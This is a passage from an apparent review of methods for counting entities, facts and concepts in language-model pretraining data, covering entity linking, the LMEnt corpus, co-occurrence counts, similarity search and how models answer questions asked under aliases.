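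These figures are too pessimistic for counting, because a program must match an entity's exact boundaries to get credit. If it marks "Bills" where the answer key has "Buffalo Bills", it gets none, even though the count for the team would be right. The variation in scores between kinds of text is more worrying, because a pretraining corpus mixes web pages, books and forum posts. An entity that people mostly discuss in informal text could be undercounted relative to one that appears mostly in newspapers.

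A linker can't pick an entity that isn't among its candidates. On a test set of web text, ReFinED's 30 candidates left out the right entity in 9% of cases for entities in its training data and 5% for entities not in its training data. An entity can also be missing from the database. When Ayoola and colleagues ran ReFinED on a billion web pages with a database of more than 90 million entities, entities were missing often enough that they had to train it on examples with no right answer.

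Rare names are especially hard to count. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used DBpedia Spotlight to link mentions to entities in the Pile and in a random 10% of the documents in OLMo 2's main pretraining mix. They counted all mentions linked to an entity (entity frequency) and the subset that use one particular name (surface frequency). Unlike a plain string count, surface frequency leaves out other things with the same name.

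Their test, RedirectQA, asks for the same fact under different names, with 30,560 combinations of fact and name. To take logarithms, they had to drop every combination with a count of zero, which left 4,284 for the Pile and 4,356 for OLMo 2, about 14% of the total for each. Some of this loss is expected, because the names include misspellings and birth names that few people write. Some may be due to linker failure, as Nishida and colleagues acknowledge. Sampling also produces zeros, since an entity that appears in ten documents of the full corpus has about a 35% chance of appearing in none of a random tenth of it. Kandpal and colleagues had also discarded questions with a count of zero, reasoning that the linker had probably made a mistake. Both studies therefore exclude many of the rarest cases, where a model has had the least chance to learn anything.

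### Annotating every reference

Neither method counts references such as "the team" or "he". To include them, Gottesman and colleagues created LMEnt by annotating all of English Wikipedia and training a set of models on it. LMEnt combines three ways of identifying a reference.

Hyperlinks are the most reliable evidence of which entity a phrase refers to, because a human editor chose the article each one leads to. But Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only an entity's first mention in an article, so the entity linker ReFinED finds further names. A coreference program called Maverick then groups all the expressions in a document that refer to the same thing. In Josh Allen's article, one group contains "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo", "the Bills", "their" and "the team".

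| Words in the article | What they refer to | What identifies them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffalo Bills" | the team | hyperlink (ReFinED also finds it) | 1 |
| "Buffalo" | the team | coreference | 1.0 |
| "the team" | the team | coreference | 1.0 |
| "Buffalo", later on | the city | ReFinED | 0.98 |

The hyperlink score is 1 if a link leads from the phrase to the entity's article and 0 otherwise. The linking score is ReFinED's confidence. The coreference score is harder to compute because Maverick groups phrases without identifying the entity they refer to. Maverick can group "the team" with "Buffalo Bills", but identifying the entity requires a member of the group that has a hyperlink or a link from ReFinED.

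If members of a group point to different entities, the program adds up the support for each one, *S*(*e*), and turns the sums into shares:

score(*e*) = exp(*S*(*e*)) / Σ exp(*S*(*e*′))

The denominator sums over all entities with some support in the group. Suppose three members point to the team with a score of 1 each, and one points to the city with 0.98. The team's share is then e³ / (e³ + e^0.98), or about 0.88. Each member adds only one score to an entity's total. Gottesman and colleagues found that otherwise a single mention identified by several methods could outweigh several separate mentions.

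A second formula helps with shortened names. The article mentions the John R. Oishei Children's Hospital in Buffalo and later just "the hospital". That phrase belongs to a group whose longer member contains both the hospital's name and the city's. The program compares "the hospital" with each, using the longest run of characters they share:

similarity = 2 × shared characters / total characters in both phrases

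"The hospital" has 12 characters and the full name, without "in Buffalo", has 34. Ignoring case, their longest shared run is "hospital" and the space before it, which is nine characters, so the similarity is 18/46, or 0.39. The longest run "the hospital" shares with "Buffalo" is "al", so that similarity is 4/19, or 0.21. The program multiplies each similarity by the confidence of its link, and it chooses the hospital if the two links are about equally certain.

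Because the scores are shares, if only one entity in a group has any support, it gets a score of 1.0, however weak that support is. A single bad link can therefore pass to every pronoun in the group with the maximum score.

Errors still appear to be uncommon. Gottesman and colleagues found three mistakes in a sample of 112 annotated mentions, or 2.7%, though the sample is so small that the true rate could be from under 1% to nearly 8%. ReFinED matched a piece of music to an Ingmar Bergman film with the same title, a Bangladeshi political slogan to a musical by Kurt Weill, and a member of an outlaw gang to a science fiction story. In each case the real subject was obscure and may have had no entry in the database. ReFinED's confidence was above 0.9 all three times, so a stricter threshold would not have removed these errors. The sample also measures only how many annotations are wrong, but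 a count depends just as much on how many references ReFinED missed.

### The LMEnt corpus and its models

The annotated corpus has 3.6 billion tokens, 7.3 million entities and 400 million mentions. Hyperlinks account for 115 million mentions, entity linking for 203 million and coreference for 310 million. These counts overlap because the methods often identify the same mention. Hyperlinks and entity linking together cover at most 318 million, so coreference alone identifies at least 82 million mentions, a fifth of the total.

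Gottesman and colleagues cut the articles into 10.5 million chunks for training. Unlike Pythia's sequences, a chunk never contains text from two documents, and the code ends a chunk early rather than split a mention. Each chunk has a known place in the training order, so a researcher can look up every training step at which the model processed a reference to the Buffalo Bills. An index retrieves the chunks that refer to a given entity. For 66% to 80% of the entities tested, it found more correct chunks than string searches did. Users can choose which of the three methods to rely on and the minimum score to require, so one set of annotations can yield several counts.

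The annotation programs process the whole article before the training code splits it into chunks, so they can match "Allen" in the second chunk to Joshua Patrick Allen, whose full name appears only in the first. The model processes each chunk separately and may not be able to determine which Allen "Allen" or "he" refers to in the second chunk. LMEnt counts these mentions anyway, so its count can include mentions that the model could not have linked to the right entity.

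LMEnt includes 12 models, with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters, each size trained for 1, 2, 4 and 6 passes over the corpus. The training code saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, about 4,000 in total. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the models score 7.4%, compared with 10.4% for the first 1-billion-parameter OLMo and 13.9% for its successor, OLMo 2. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together, they score 66%, the same as the first OLMo and eight points below OLMo 2. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the overall gap to rare facts.

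### The price of a better count

Counting entities takes far more computing than counting strings. Kandpal and colleagues' entity counts took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. That is roughly 2,700 core-days, about ten times what Liu and colleagues used to build an infini-gram index of a larger corpus. Running ReFinED on a billion web pages took 27,000 machine-hours, on machines with one modest graphics processor each. At that rate, the 3.1 billion documents behind the largest OLMo 2 model would take about 84,000 machine-hours, which is expensive for a university group but possible.

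Full annotation is much harder to scale. LMEnt's pipeline fully occupied eight H100 graphics processors for five days, or 40 processor-days, to annotate 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, the 4.6 trillion tokens behind the largest OLMo 2 model would take about 51,000 processor-days. Coreference is especially demanding because its memory use grows steeply with document length. The original version of Maverick, a coreference program, used 40 to 50 gigabytes for a document of 15,000 tokens. Gottesman and colleagues replaced part of the program and ran it on windows of up to 50,000 tokens, so mentions of the same entity in an article longer than that can end up in several separate groups.

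Researchers only have to do this work once per corpus if they publish the results. Kandpal and colleagues released their entity data for all five corpora, and LMEnt's annotations are public. Publishing them also weakens the argument for counting strings because anyone can repeat the count exactly. Two people who use the same released annotations and thresholds will get the same number, although a new linker would produce a different one.

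LMEnt has been published, but it covers only Wikipedia, where editors supply the hyperlinks, almost every article is about one entity, and the writing is tidy. Its corpus is about 0.09% the size of OLMo 2's. Gottesman and colleagues suggest applying the pipeline to other sources using only entity linking, which still worked reasonably well without the other two methods, but they have not done so.

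The models are also limited. The largest has 1 billion parameters, and all of them are weak outside factual recall. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, the best LMEnt model scores 33%. Guessing would score 25%, and OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model scores 69%. A relationship between entity counts and these models' internals may not hold in a model a hundred times larger that learned mostly from web pages, where names are messier and nobody has labeled which entity each one refers to.

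## The case for counting facts and concepts

Even a perfect count of references to Georgia and Tbilisi would not show how often writers mentioned that Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia. Some researchers think the number of these mentions is what matters, because a model can learn the fact from any passage that expresses it, whether the writer used "Tbilisi, the Georgian capital", "the government in Tbilisi" or a sentence in Russian. On this view, the names are only evidence that a passage might express the fact.

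The view applies to concepts as well as facts, though concepts often have no standard name. A program can search for "Georgia", but nobody can list every way of conveying that historians study the past.

Exact search misses even trivial rewording. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses infini-gram to count copies of sentences from books. It treats each count as a minimum because a curly quote or a moved line break produces a different token sequence. Such a count is hardly ever too high for a sentence of 10 to 16 words.

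### The subject and object as a stand-in for the fact

The usual shortcut is to count a fact whenever its subject and object appear together. The idea comes from distant supervision, a method for training programs to extract facts from text. Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) used it in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* to get more training examples than people could label by hand. They took 1.8 million known pairs, such as a person and their birthplace, from Freebase, a public database of facts. They then treated any Wikipedia sentence containing both members of a pair as a possible example of the relation.

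Mintz and colleagues assumed only that a sentence containing a pair of related entities might express their relation. Freebase lists Nantes as a place in France, but a sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France is poor evidence of where Nantes is. So they pooled the evidence from all the sentences that contained a pair and trained a classifier to learn which wordings to trust. The classifier extracted 10,000 new facts, of which about 68% were correct. This 68% is the classifier's precision, not the share of co-occurrences that express a fact.

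Researchers who count facts have kept the assumption but dropped the classifier, so a misleading sentence adds as much to the count as a clear one. They also can't separate two relations between the same pair. Mintz and colleagues point out that a phrase like "Steven Spielberg's film" fits a director, a writer or a producer. A co-occurrence count for Spielberg and *Saving Private Ryan* would be the same for all three roles.

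In *T-REx*, Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) measured how often a sentence that names a fact's subject and object also mentions the fact itself. They used a program to match facts from Wikidata with the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, then asked people to check 2,600 of the matches. At least five people judged each match, with instructions to accept it only if the text explicitly mentioned the fact. When the program required only that the subject and object appear in the same sentence, 88% of its matches were correct. When it also required the relation's name or one of its aliases, such as "capital", 95.7% were correct.

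The average hides large differences between relations:

| Relation | Correct when subject and object share a sentence | Correct when the sentence also names the relation |
|---|---|---|
| date of birth | 100% | 100% |
| country of citizenship | 91% | 100% |
| spouse | 75% | 94% |
| capital | 40% | 100% |
| shares border with | 14% | 100% |

People mention a country and its capital together for many reasons. "Jonathan Swift was born in Dublin, Ireland" contains both names but doesn't convey that Dublin is the capital. By contrast, someone who writes a person's name next to their exact date of birth is nearly always stating when that person was born.

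Requiring the relation's name removes most of these errors, but also most of the correct matches. The program found 11.1 million matches without the requirement and 1.2 million with it. If the measured accuracies hold for the whole dataset, the stricter rule keeps only about 12% of the correct matches. It misses phrases like "Tbilisi, Georgia's seat of government", which state the fact without using the word "capital" or any alias on the list.

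A third rule did best, at 97.8%. It assumes that every sentence in a paragraph is about the subject of the article, so it catches "He was born in Brixton" in the article on David Bowie. The assumption suits an encyclopedia, but forum threads and news pages often have no single subject.

### How far the measured accuracy carries over

Merullo and colleagues cite T-REx for the claim that co-occurrence is a good approximation of how often text mentions a fact. Their own results support counting pairs over counting names. Across the factual relations they studied, causality (the share of edits through an LRE that change the model's answer as intended) correlated at 0.82 with subject-object co-occurrence, 0.66 with subject frequency alone, and 0.59 with object frequency alone. Similarly, Kandpal and colleagues found that counts of one entity stop predicting accuracy when the pair almost never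 co-occurs.

The 88% figure doesn't transfer to the counts by Merullo and colleagues. Elsahar and colleagues checked single sentences in edited prose and used a program to identify the entities, while Merullo and colleagues searched web text for strings and counted pairs over whole training sequences. Kandpal and colleagues ran a check closer to this setting and found that only a third of the counted documents contained enough information to answer the question.

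These errors probably do only limited damage to the correlation. If 40% of the co-occurrences for capitals express the fact and all of them do for dates of birth, the count for capitals is too high by a factor of 2.5, or 0.40 in log10 units. For shared borders, the error is a factor of seven, or 0.85. Average counts differ by far more than this between relations. Stars and their constellations co-occur about 21 times in the corpus, whereas good LREs form consistently only in relations that average 1,000 or more. Errors of this size can change the order of relations with similar counts, but they don't move relations from one end of the range to the other.

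Merullo and colleagues also speculate that the way a text presents a fact has little effect on whether a linear representation forms. They infer this partly from how strong the correlation already is, and did not test it. Their batch search records the exact position of every term, so a researcher could repeat the analysis and count only pairs that appear a few words apart.

### Counting sentence by sentence

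A tighter window is the simplest improvement. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted a fact whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence. They accepted aliases, ignored letter case and used lemmatization, which reduces each word to its dictionary form so that "airplanes" matches "airplane". Any sentence that mentions both the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes adds one to the count for the plane's manufacturer, even if it doesn't mention who built the plane.

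Christoph and colleagues applied the method to English Wikipedia and trained eight small models on the same text, covering four architectures and ranging from 172 to 432 million parameters. They tested the models on BEAR, a set of facts for which the model ranks several possible answers. The models answered 26 to 33% of questions correctly when the fact had fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and 79 to 89% when it had more.

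They also fitted a curve for the probability that a model recalls a fact with *x* matching sentences:

*F*(*x*) = 1 − (*L*₀ + *x*₀ / (1 + *x*)^α)

Here *L*₀ is an error rate that no amount of exposure removes, *x*₀ sets the starting point, and α measures how quickly a model learns. The fit gave *L*₀ = 0 and *x*₀ = 0.88, so a model has a 12% chance of answering correctly when the program found no matching sentence. Christoph and colleagues suggest that the program may have missed sentences that express the fact, or that the model may have guessed from related facts.

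The 12% figure is rough because the curve fits frequent facts badly. For the best model, with α = 0.120, the curve predicts 62% accuracy at 1,000 matches and 78% at 100,000, but the model correctly answered 85% of the questions with at least 1,024 matches.

Sentence-level counting takes little compute because it needs only a list of aliases and some simple language rules, with no neural network. It has two main sources of error. The first is ambiguous aliases, which Christoph and colleagues acknowledge and would address with an entity linker. For example, "Boeing" is an alias for the manufacturer but also part of the name "Boeing 747", so a program that allows overlapping matches would count the fact that Boeing makes the 747 every time a sentence contains the plane's full name. The second is facts spread over more than one sentence. If a paragraph introduces Tbilisi and then continues with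 "It is the capital of Georgia", the subject and object are in different sentences, so this method misses the fact.

### Knowledge without a fixed wording

The shortcut suits facts about countries and companies because both the subject and the object have names. When Merullo and colleagues tried the same analysis on eight commonsense relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was only 0.42.

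One of these relations links a task to the kind of person who does it, such as "researching history" to "historian". People explain what a historian is in many ways, few of which contain the exact words "researching history", so the count for this pair captures a small and arbitrary part of the relevant text. Merullo and colleagues consider the shortcut more convincing for the color of a fruit's outside, because someone explaining that coconuts are brown will probably use both words. Social associations are even harder to count. Models associate pilots with men, but "man" isn't the answer to a question about pilots in the way that "Paris" is the answer to a question about France.

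Someone who favors counting meanings would blame the low correlation on bad counts. If frequency mattered as much for commonsense relations as for factual ones, and the scores were equally noisy, the formula for random error from the first section implies that the commonsense counts would be about 26% as reliable as the factual counts, since (0.42 / 0.82)² ≈ 0.26. Counts this unreliable are plausible for phrases like "researching history".

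But the result could also mean that frequency matters less for this kind of knowledge, or it could be due to chance. If each relation contributes one data point, a correlation of 0.42 from eight relations has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.87. Only a better count could distinguish these explanations.

### The same fact in another language

A fact can also appear in a language that the search doesn't cover. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. For each language, they counted the Dolma documents that contained both the subject and the object in that language. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

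The model also answered some questions about rare facts correctly. For each language, Liu, Wang and colleagues found the count that best separated correct from incorrect answers. The model correctly answered only 7 facts below this cutoff in English, but 296 in Chinese and 209 in Arabic. The researchers argue that the model learned these facts mainly from English text and transferred them to the other languages. As evidence, they show that the model represented these questions more like their English versions than it did when it got rare facts wrong.

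Some of the 296 surprising answers may be lucky guesses, because the answers cluster in relations with few possible options, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. The rest are a problem for any count that covers only one language.

Adding up the counts from all languages would overcorrect. The model answered about 80% of the English questions after 50,000 training steps, but its accuracy in most other languages stayed well below that in English throughout training, even though the training data contained the same facts in English. An English sentence about Tbilisi evidently helps the model less with a Greek question than a Greek sentence would. This is evidence against the purest version of the view, that only a passage's content matters and not its wording.

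Counts for languages that share an alphabet are already mixed. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so the French count for this pair includes English documents. The Chinese names for the two places rarely appear outside Chinese texts. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of identical names and found that their conclusions held, but they suggest that future work first identify each document's language.

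### Searching for similar words

Several newer tools search for passages with a similar meaning instead of the same characters. Most of them represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors measures how closely their directions match, and it equals 1 when the directions are the same.

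*SoftMatcha* (2025) uses word vectors to search a corpus of 3.4 billion words in under a tenth of a second. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) extended the approach to the 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Such searches are difficult because the number of possible variants multiplies with every word in the query. If each of three words has 50 near-synonyms, there are 125,000 combinations to look up.

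Their program avoids most of this work by building the phrase one word at a time. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists the words similar to "olympics" and discards any that don't occur in the corpus. It then extends each remaining word with variants of "gold", discards the pairs that don't occur, and does the same for "medal". Most combinations of synonyms never appear in real text, so the list stays short.

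A search for "olympics gold medalist" gives these five closest phrases:

| Phrase in the corpus | Similarity to the query | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
| olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
| olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |

The four phrases about gold medals occur 119,616 times in total, and an exact search for the query would find 0.7% of those occurrences. No similarity cutoff gives exactly the right list, because any cutoff that includes "olympic gold medallist" also includes "olympics silver medalist", which refers to different people. The error adds only 500 occurrences here, but it would be larger if the wrong phrase were more common.

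This confusion is typical of word vectors. "Gold", "silver" and "bronze" appear in nearly the same contexts, so their vectors are similar. The same is true of many words that must be distinguished to count facts, such as the names of neighboring countries.

Yoneda and colleagues measured errors in a search for test questions that had leaked into FineWeb-Edu. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and a similarity search flagged another 36. They inspected those 36 by hand and found that 29 were real leaks. In 11 of the 29, the corpus contained the same problem with different numbers, such as a sum of 139 instead of 25. These count as leaked test questions, but they state different facts, so only 18 of the 36 matches would be correct in a count of facts.

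The search also misses many paraphrases. It compares texts word by word and in order, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", or "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia" with "Georgia's government sits in Tbilisi". For English it uses GloVe, which gives each word a single vector, so "Georgia" has the same vector whether it means the American state or the country in the Caucasus.

The FineWeb-Edu index, including the text, occupies 21.6 terabytes and took 54 hours to build on a machine with 128 processors. Most searches finish in under 0.3 seconds. In the tests, each search returned the 20 most similar phrases, but about nine-tenths of English queries had at least 20 phrases above the minimum similarity. A researcher who wants to count all the matches would need to request many more.

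Dense vector search turns a whole passage into one vector and finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can find a paraphrase that shares no words with the query. But, as *SoftMatcha* notes, it tends to find text on the same broad topic, so a passage about Georgian politics may be as close to the query as one that names Georgia's capital. It also returns a ranked list of passages, and the researcher has to decide where in the list the fact stops appearing.

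### Lists of paraphrases from a language model

A researcher can ask a language model for different ways to phrase something and count each one with exact search, without building a special index. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) does this to test whether counts help predict when a model will make things up. GPT-4o reads a question and lists its key phrases, in their standard form and in paraphrase. The method then counts each phrase in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus, and averages the counts.

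Averaging the counts of an idea's phrasings is a questionable way to measure exposure to it. If two phrasings occur 900 and 100 times, their average is 500. Including a third that occurs 20 times lowers the average to 340, even though the total rises from 1,000 to 1,020. A sum avoids this problem, provided that no phrasing contains another.

*Counting Clues* (2025) applies a similar method to medical exam questions. GPT-4o extracts the symptoms and other concepts from a question and marks whether the patient has each one. Infini-gram then counts how often each concept the patient has co-occurs with each possible diagnosis in Dolma or RedPajama, including variants in spacing and capitalization. The marks apply only to the exam question, so a web page explaining that a disease does *not* cause fever still counts as evidence linking the two.

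These methods take little more compute than ordinary string counting, since the language model processes each question only once. They miss any phrasing that the model didn't generate, and they count every use of a phrase, whatever it means in context.

### Filtering the matches with a model

Research on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with captions, offers a way to handle the second problem. To estimate how often a concept appears, *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses ChatGPT to list common ways of referring to it, a string search to collect the captions that contain any of them, and the language model Llama 2 to discard the irrelevant ones. This keeps captions about construction cranes out of the count for the bird.

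*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) has the advantage of a second source of evidence, the images. It counts concepts in the captions, uses an image-tagging model to count them in the images, and then counts the cases where both agree. It finds that a model needs exponentially more examples of a concept for each equal improvement in performance. The main analysis excludes concepts with a count of zero, following Kandpal and colleagues, who had attributed such zeros to entity-linker errors. When the study included these concepts, the models did clearly worse on them than on the others, so at least some zeros reflect real rarity.

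For text, *Conceptizer* (2026) uses a similar filter to build a vocabulary of concepts for training language models. It takes up to 25 occurrences of a word in FineWeb-Edu and collects possible synonyms from language models and WordNet, a dictionary database. A 120-billion-parameter model then judges which synonyms fit each sentence. A synonym's weight is the share of times the judge kept it. The judge's answers vary from run to run, so a single run can miss a borderline synonym.

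These weights are unsuitable for counting a concept because they measure how well one word can replace another. "Doctor" can replace "physician" in almost any sentence, so its weight would be close to 1. A count of the concept needs the share of all uses of "doctor" that mean a physician, which is lower because many people called "doctor" have a doctorate in a field such as history or chemistry.

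### Judging a sample of passages

The most direct way to count a fact is to have a language model read every passage that might contain it. For a pair of names that co-occurs a million times, this takes a million judgments, and a study of thousands of facts would need far more. Judging a random sample needs far fewer. Suppose the model reads 100 randomly chosen co-occurrences for a relation and finds that 40 express the fact. The standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, and an error of that size changes the base-10 logarithm of the estimated count by only about 0.05. At 100 judgments per relation, the 24 relations in Merullo and colleagues' main analysis would take 2,400 judgments.

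The judge's mistakes distort the estimate more when few passages express the fact. Suppose it accepts 90% of the passages that do and wrongly accepts 10% of those that don't. If the true share is 40%, the estimate is 42%, which is close. If the true share is 5%, the estimate is 14%, nearly three times too high. The correction is therefore least reliable for relations like shared borders, where co-occurrence counts most need correcting. Sampling co-occurrences also misses passages that express the fact without using either name. And it can't show whether a paraphrase teaches a model more than another copy would, which takes experiments that change the training text.

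People don't always agree on whether a text expresses a fact. In checks by Elsahar and colleagues, an average of about 3% of judges disagreed with the majority on whether a text gave someone's date of birth, compared with 31% on whether it conveyed that two places share a border.

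## Whether aliases and ambiguous names change the correlation

Adding "Sakartvelo" to a search for Georgia changes the count, but it changes a study's conclusions only if the new count is more accurate and better predicts what a model has learned. Gottesman and colleagues used their LMEnt corpus to test how accurate the searches are. Nishida and colleagues tested which count predicts a model's answers by asking for the same fact under different names.

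### Searching with and without aliases

LMEnt's index can find a passage about Buffalo, New York, where the only reference to it is "the city". Gottesman and colleagues compared the index with four string searches on 1,000 entities, chosen to include rare and common ones. Two searches were case-sensitive, like infini-gram, and two were case-insensitive, like WIMBD. In each pair, one searched only for the entity's canonical name, and the other also searched for all its aliases in Wikidata.

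LMEnt compared its index with string searches by drawing up to 100 passages per entity at random from those each method had found. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each passage mentioned the entity. LMEnt's index had more accepted passages than the string search for 66.3% to 80.4% of entities, depending on the search.

The index also stayed precise as it returned more passages, with the judge accepting at least 97% of them. Precision fell to 84% with the case-sensitive search for the canonical name and to 27% with the case-insensitive search that included aliases.

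Adding aliases made string search about 40% worse, whether or not it matched case. A search with aliases still finds every passage that the canonical name finds, but it also returns false matches, which leave fewer correct passages in a sample of 100.

Suppose a search for "Buffalo, New York" returns 500 passages, of which 475 are about the city. Adding the city's aliases to the search returns another 200 correct passages, but one alias, "City of Light", also returns 3,000 about Paris. The expanded search has 675 correct passages out of 3,700, so a random sample of 100 would contain about 18 correct ones, compared with about 95 for the canonical name alone.

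Both methods also get the count wrong. If the true number is 675, the canonical name's count of 500 is too low by 0.13 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the alias list's count of 3,700 is too high by 0.74. The second error depends on how much people write about Paris, which is unrelated to Buffalo.

String search did relatively well on the most heavily linked entities, which make up about 0.3% of those in Wikipedia. LMEnt still outperformed it on at least 60% of them, but usually by 25 passages or fewer. For moderately common entities, LMEnt outperformed it by at least 20 passages in 40% of cases. Searches for the canonical name sometimes found nothing for these entities, and found fewer than ten passages for some of the most common ones. Uneven errors like these tend to weaken a correlation.

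The comparison probably understates what LMEnt finds. The judge was given only 130 characters around each mention and was instructed to reject passages that didn't use the entity's name. If a passage refers to Donald Trump only as "his", the judge can't identify him. Removing LMEnt's coreference annotations, which cover such references, therefore made little difference to the results.

A better count doesn't necessarily change the correlation. Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer tracked accuracy better than Wikipedia page views. They didn't make the same comparison with a string count, so their results don't show how much of the relationship it would have missed.

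### Whether "he" counts as much as a name

Gottesman and colleagues also tested whether it matters how a passage refers to an entity. For each fact, they took the training steps in which the subject and answer appeared together and calculated the share in which the text referred to both by name ("Donald Trump") rather than by a pronoun or a phrase like "the 47th president".

For facts with 10 to 1,000 such steps, this share was slightly higher among the facts that the 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model recalled correctly. The gap was larger for facts with more than 1,000 steps. Rare facts showed no difference because both entities appeared by name in all of their steps.

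An entity count that gives "he" the same weight as a full name may therefore overstate how much a model could learn. The evidence is only a correlation, and facts with many explicit mentions may be easier to learn for other reasons. Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether explicit names help by replacing pronouns with names in the training text.

### The same question under another name

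Wikipedia forwards readers from alternative titles to the right article. For example, "NYT" leads to *The New York Times*, and editors have labeled that redirect as an initialism. Nishida and colleagues used these labels to build RedirectQA, which has 14,672 facts and, for their subjects, 15,888 alternative names in three groups:

- alternative names and abbreviations, such as pseudonyms, birth names and initialisms
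- spelling variants, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee"
- common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo"

In a pilot on an older set of questions, they asked Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, for each fact under the canonical name and under another name. The 14,489 pairs of questions came out as follows:

| | Correct under canonical name | Wrong under canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under other name | 4,285 | 608 |
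| Wrong under other name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The model answered correctly under only one of the two names in 23.7% of pairs. This figure understates the effect, since in almost half of all pairs the outcomes matched only because both answers were wrong. Of the 7,106 questions that the model answered correctly under the canonical name, it got 40% wrong under the other name.

Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Conversely, it gave José García Castro's sport as "baseball" but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II. The title of a Wikipedia article is therefore not always the best name to use in a test.

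Nishida and colleagues then ran the full dataset on 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Spelling variants changed the outcome least, alternative names and abbreviations changed it most, and common errors mostly fell in between. Initialisms were especially hard for the models, while longer versions of a name were easier, possibly because they contain more clues. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but none was fully consistent. A second wording of each question produced much the same pattern.

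Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, found a similar gap in a smaller test. They asked Llama 2 7B when organizations were founded and where they were headquartered, using each organization's various names. The most common answer made up 71% of answers for 20 organizations that each have similar-looking names, and 39% for 20 that each have different-looking names.

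The frequency of the name used in a question and the total frequency of all the entity's names can both be relevant. Only the first would matter if a model stored facts separately under each name, and only the total would matter if it treated the names as interchangeable.

### Which frequency predicts the answer

To compare the two, Nishida and colleagues used entity frequency (all names) and surface frequency (only the name in the question). These are the Pearson correlations between the logarithm of each count and Pythia-12B's accuracy:

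| | Canonical names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Entity frequency | 0.244 | 0.196 |
| Surface frequency | 0.197 | 0.146 |
| Entity frequency, controlling for surface frequency | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| Surface frequency, controlling for entity frequency | −0.009 | 0.064 |

Once entity frequency is known, surface frequency adds nothing for canonical names, but for other names both contribute. For example, Jack Back is an alias of David Guetta. A model's accuracy on a question about "Jack Back" can be predicted better by knowing both how often people write that name and how often they write about Guetta under any name.

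The published correlations imply that the logarithms of the two counts correlate at about 0.83 for canonical names, but only about 0.46 for other names. The canonical name usually accounts for a large share of an entity's mentions, so its frequency is a good stand-in for the total, unlike a pseudonym's.

The −0.009 has two possible explanations. A model may combine what it learns about a person under different names. Or the surface count may be a noisier measure of the same exposure, since it includes only exact matches of the name. If so, its correlation with accuracy should be about 0.244 × 0.83, or 0.20, which is what Nishida and colleagues found. Noise doesn't explain the result for other names, where the same calculation gives 0.09 and the observed correlation is 0.146.

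The pattern for canonical names holds in all ten models with a public pretraining corpus. Entity frequency has a partial correlation of 0.10 to 0.20 after controlling for surface frequency, while surface frequency has one of −0.08 to 0.01 after controlling for entity frequency. Results for other names vary more. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the partial correlation for these names is 0.114 for surface frequency and 0.065 for entity frequency.

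These correlations are all much weaker than the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found between co-occurrence and causality. A correlation of 0.244 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. One reason is that each data point here is a single fact, scored right or wrong in two wordings, whereas Merullo and colleagues averaged over whole relations.

### What dropping the zeros does

The frequency analysis excludes most of the dataset. For the Pile, dropping the zero counts left 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name and completely removed 12,560 of the 14,672 facts.

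Dropping items with low counts narrows the range of counts, which usually weakens a correlation. If a filter halves the standard deviation of the log counts and the relationship is linear, a correlation of 0.40 falls to about 0.21. The true link between frequency and accuracy may therefore be stronger than the table shows.

The filter may also bias the comparison toward entity frequency over surface frequency. It removes names the linker never found, even if the entity is famous under another name. This prevents the strongest test of surface frequency, which compares names a model has seen with names it hasn't.

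Nishida and colleagues ran a check that supports this concern, although they designed it to test whether very rare names had produced the result. They repeated the analysis using only alternative names with a surface frequency above 10. The partial correlation for entity frequency rose in all ten models, while the one for surface frequency fell in nine and stayed the same in the other. Each change was small, but if removing rare names favors entity frequency, removing names with a count of zero probably did too.

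Many of the zeros are probably wrong. The Pile includes English Wikipedia, and every subject in RedirectQA has a Wikipedia article, so the Pile should mention each subject at least once unless the article is newer than the corpus. If the linker finds no mentions, it has probably missed them or assigned them to something else. Keeping these items with a count of zero would wrongly treat some well-known people as unknown.

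A string search can help separate the two cases. If neither the linker nor infini-gram finds a name, it is probably absent from the corpus, and a researcher can keep it in the analysis by adding one to every count. If the linker finds nothing but infini-gram finds thousands of matches, a researcher needs to read a sample of them.

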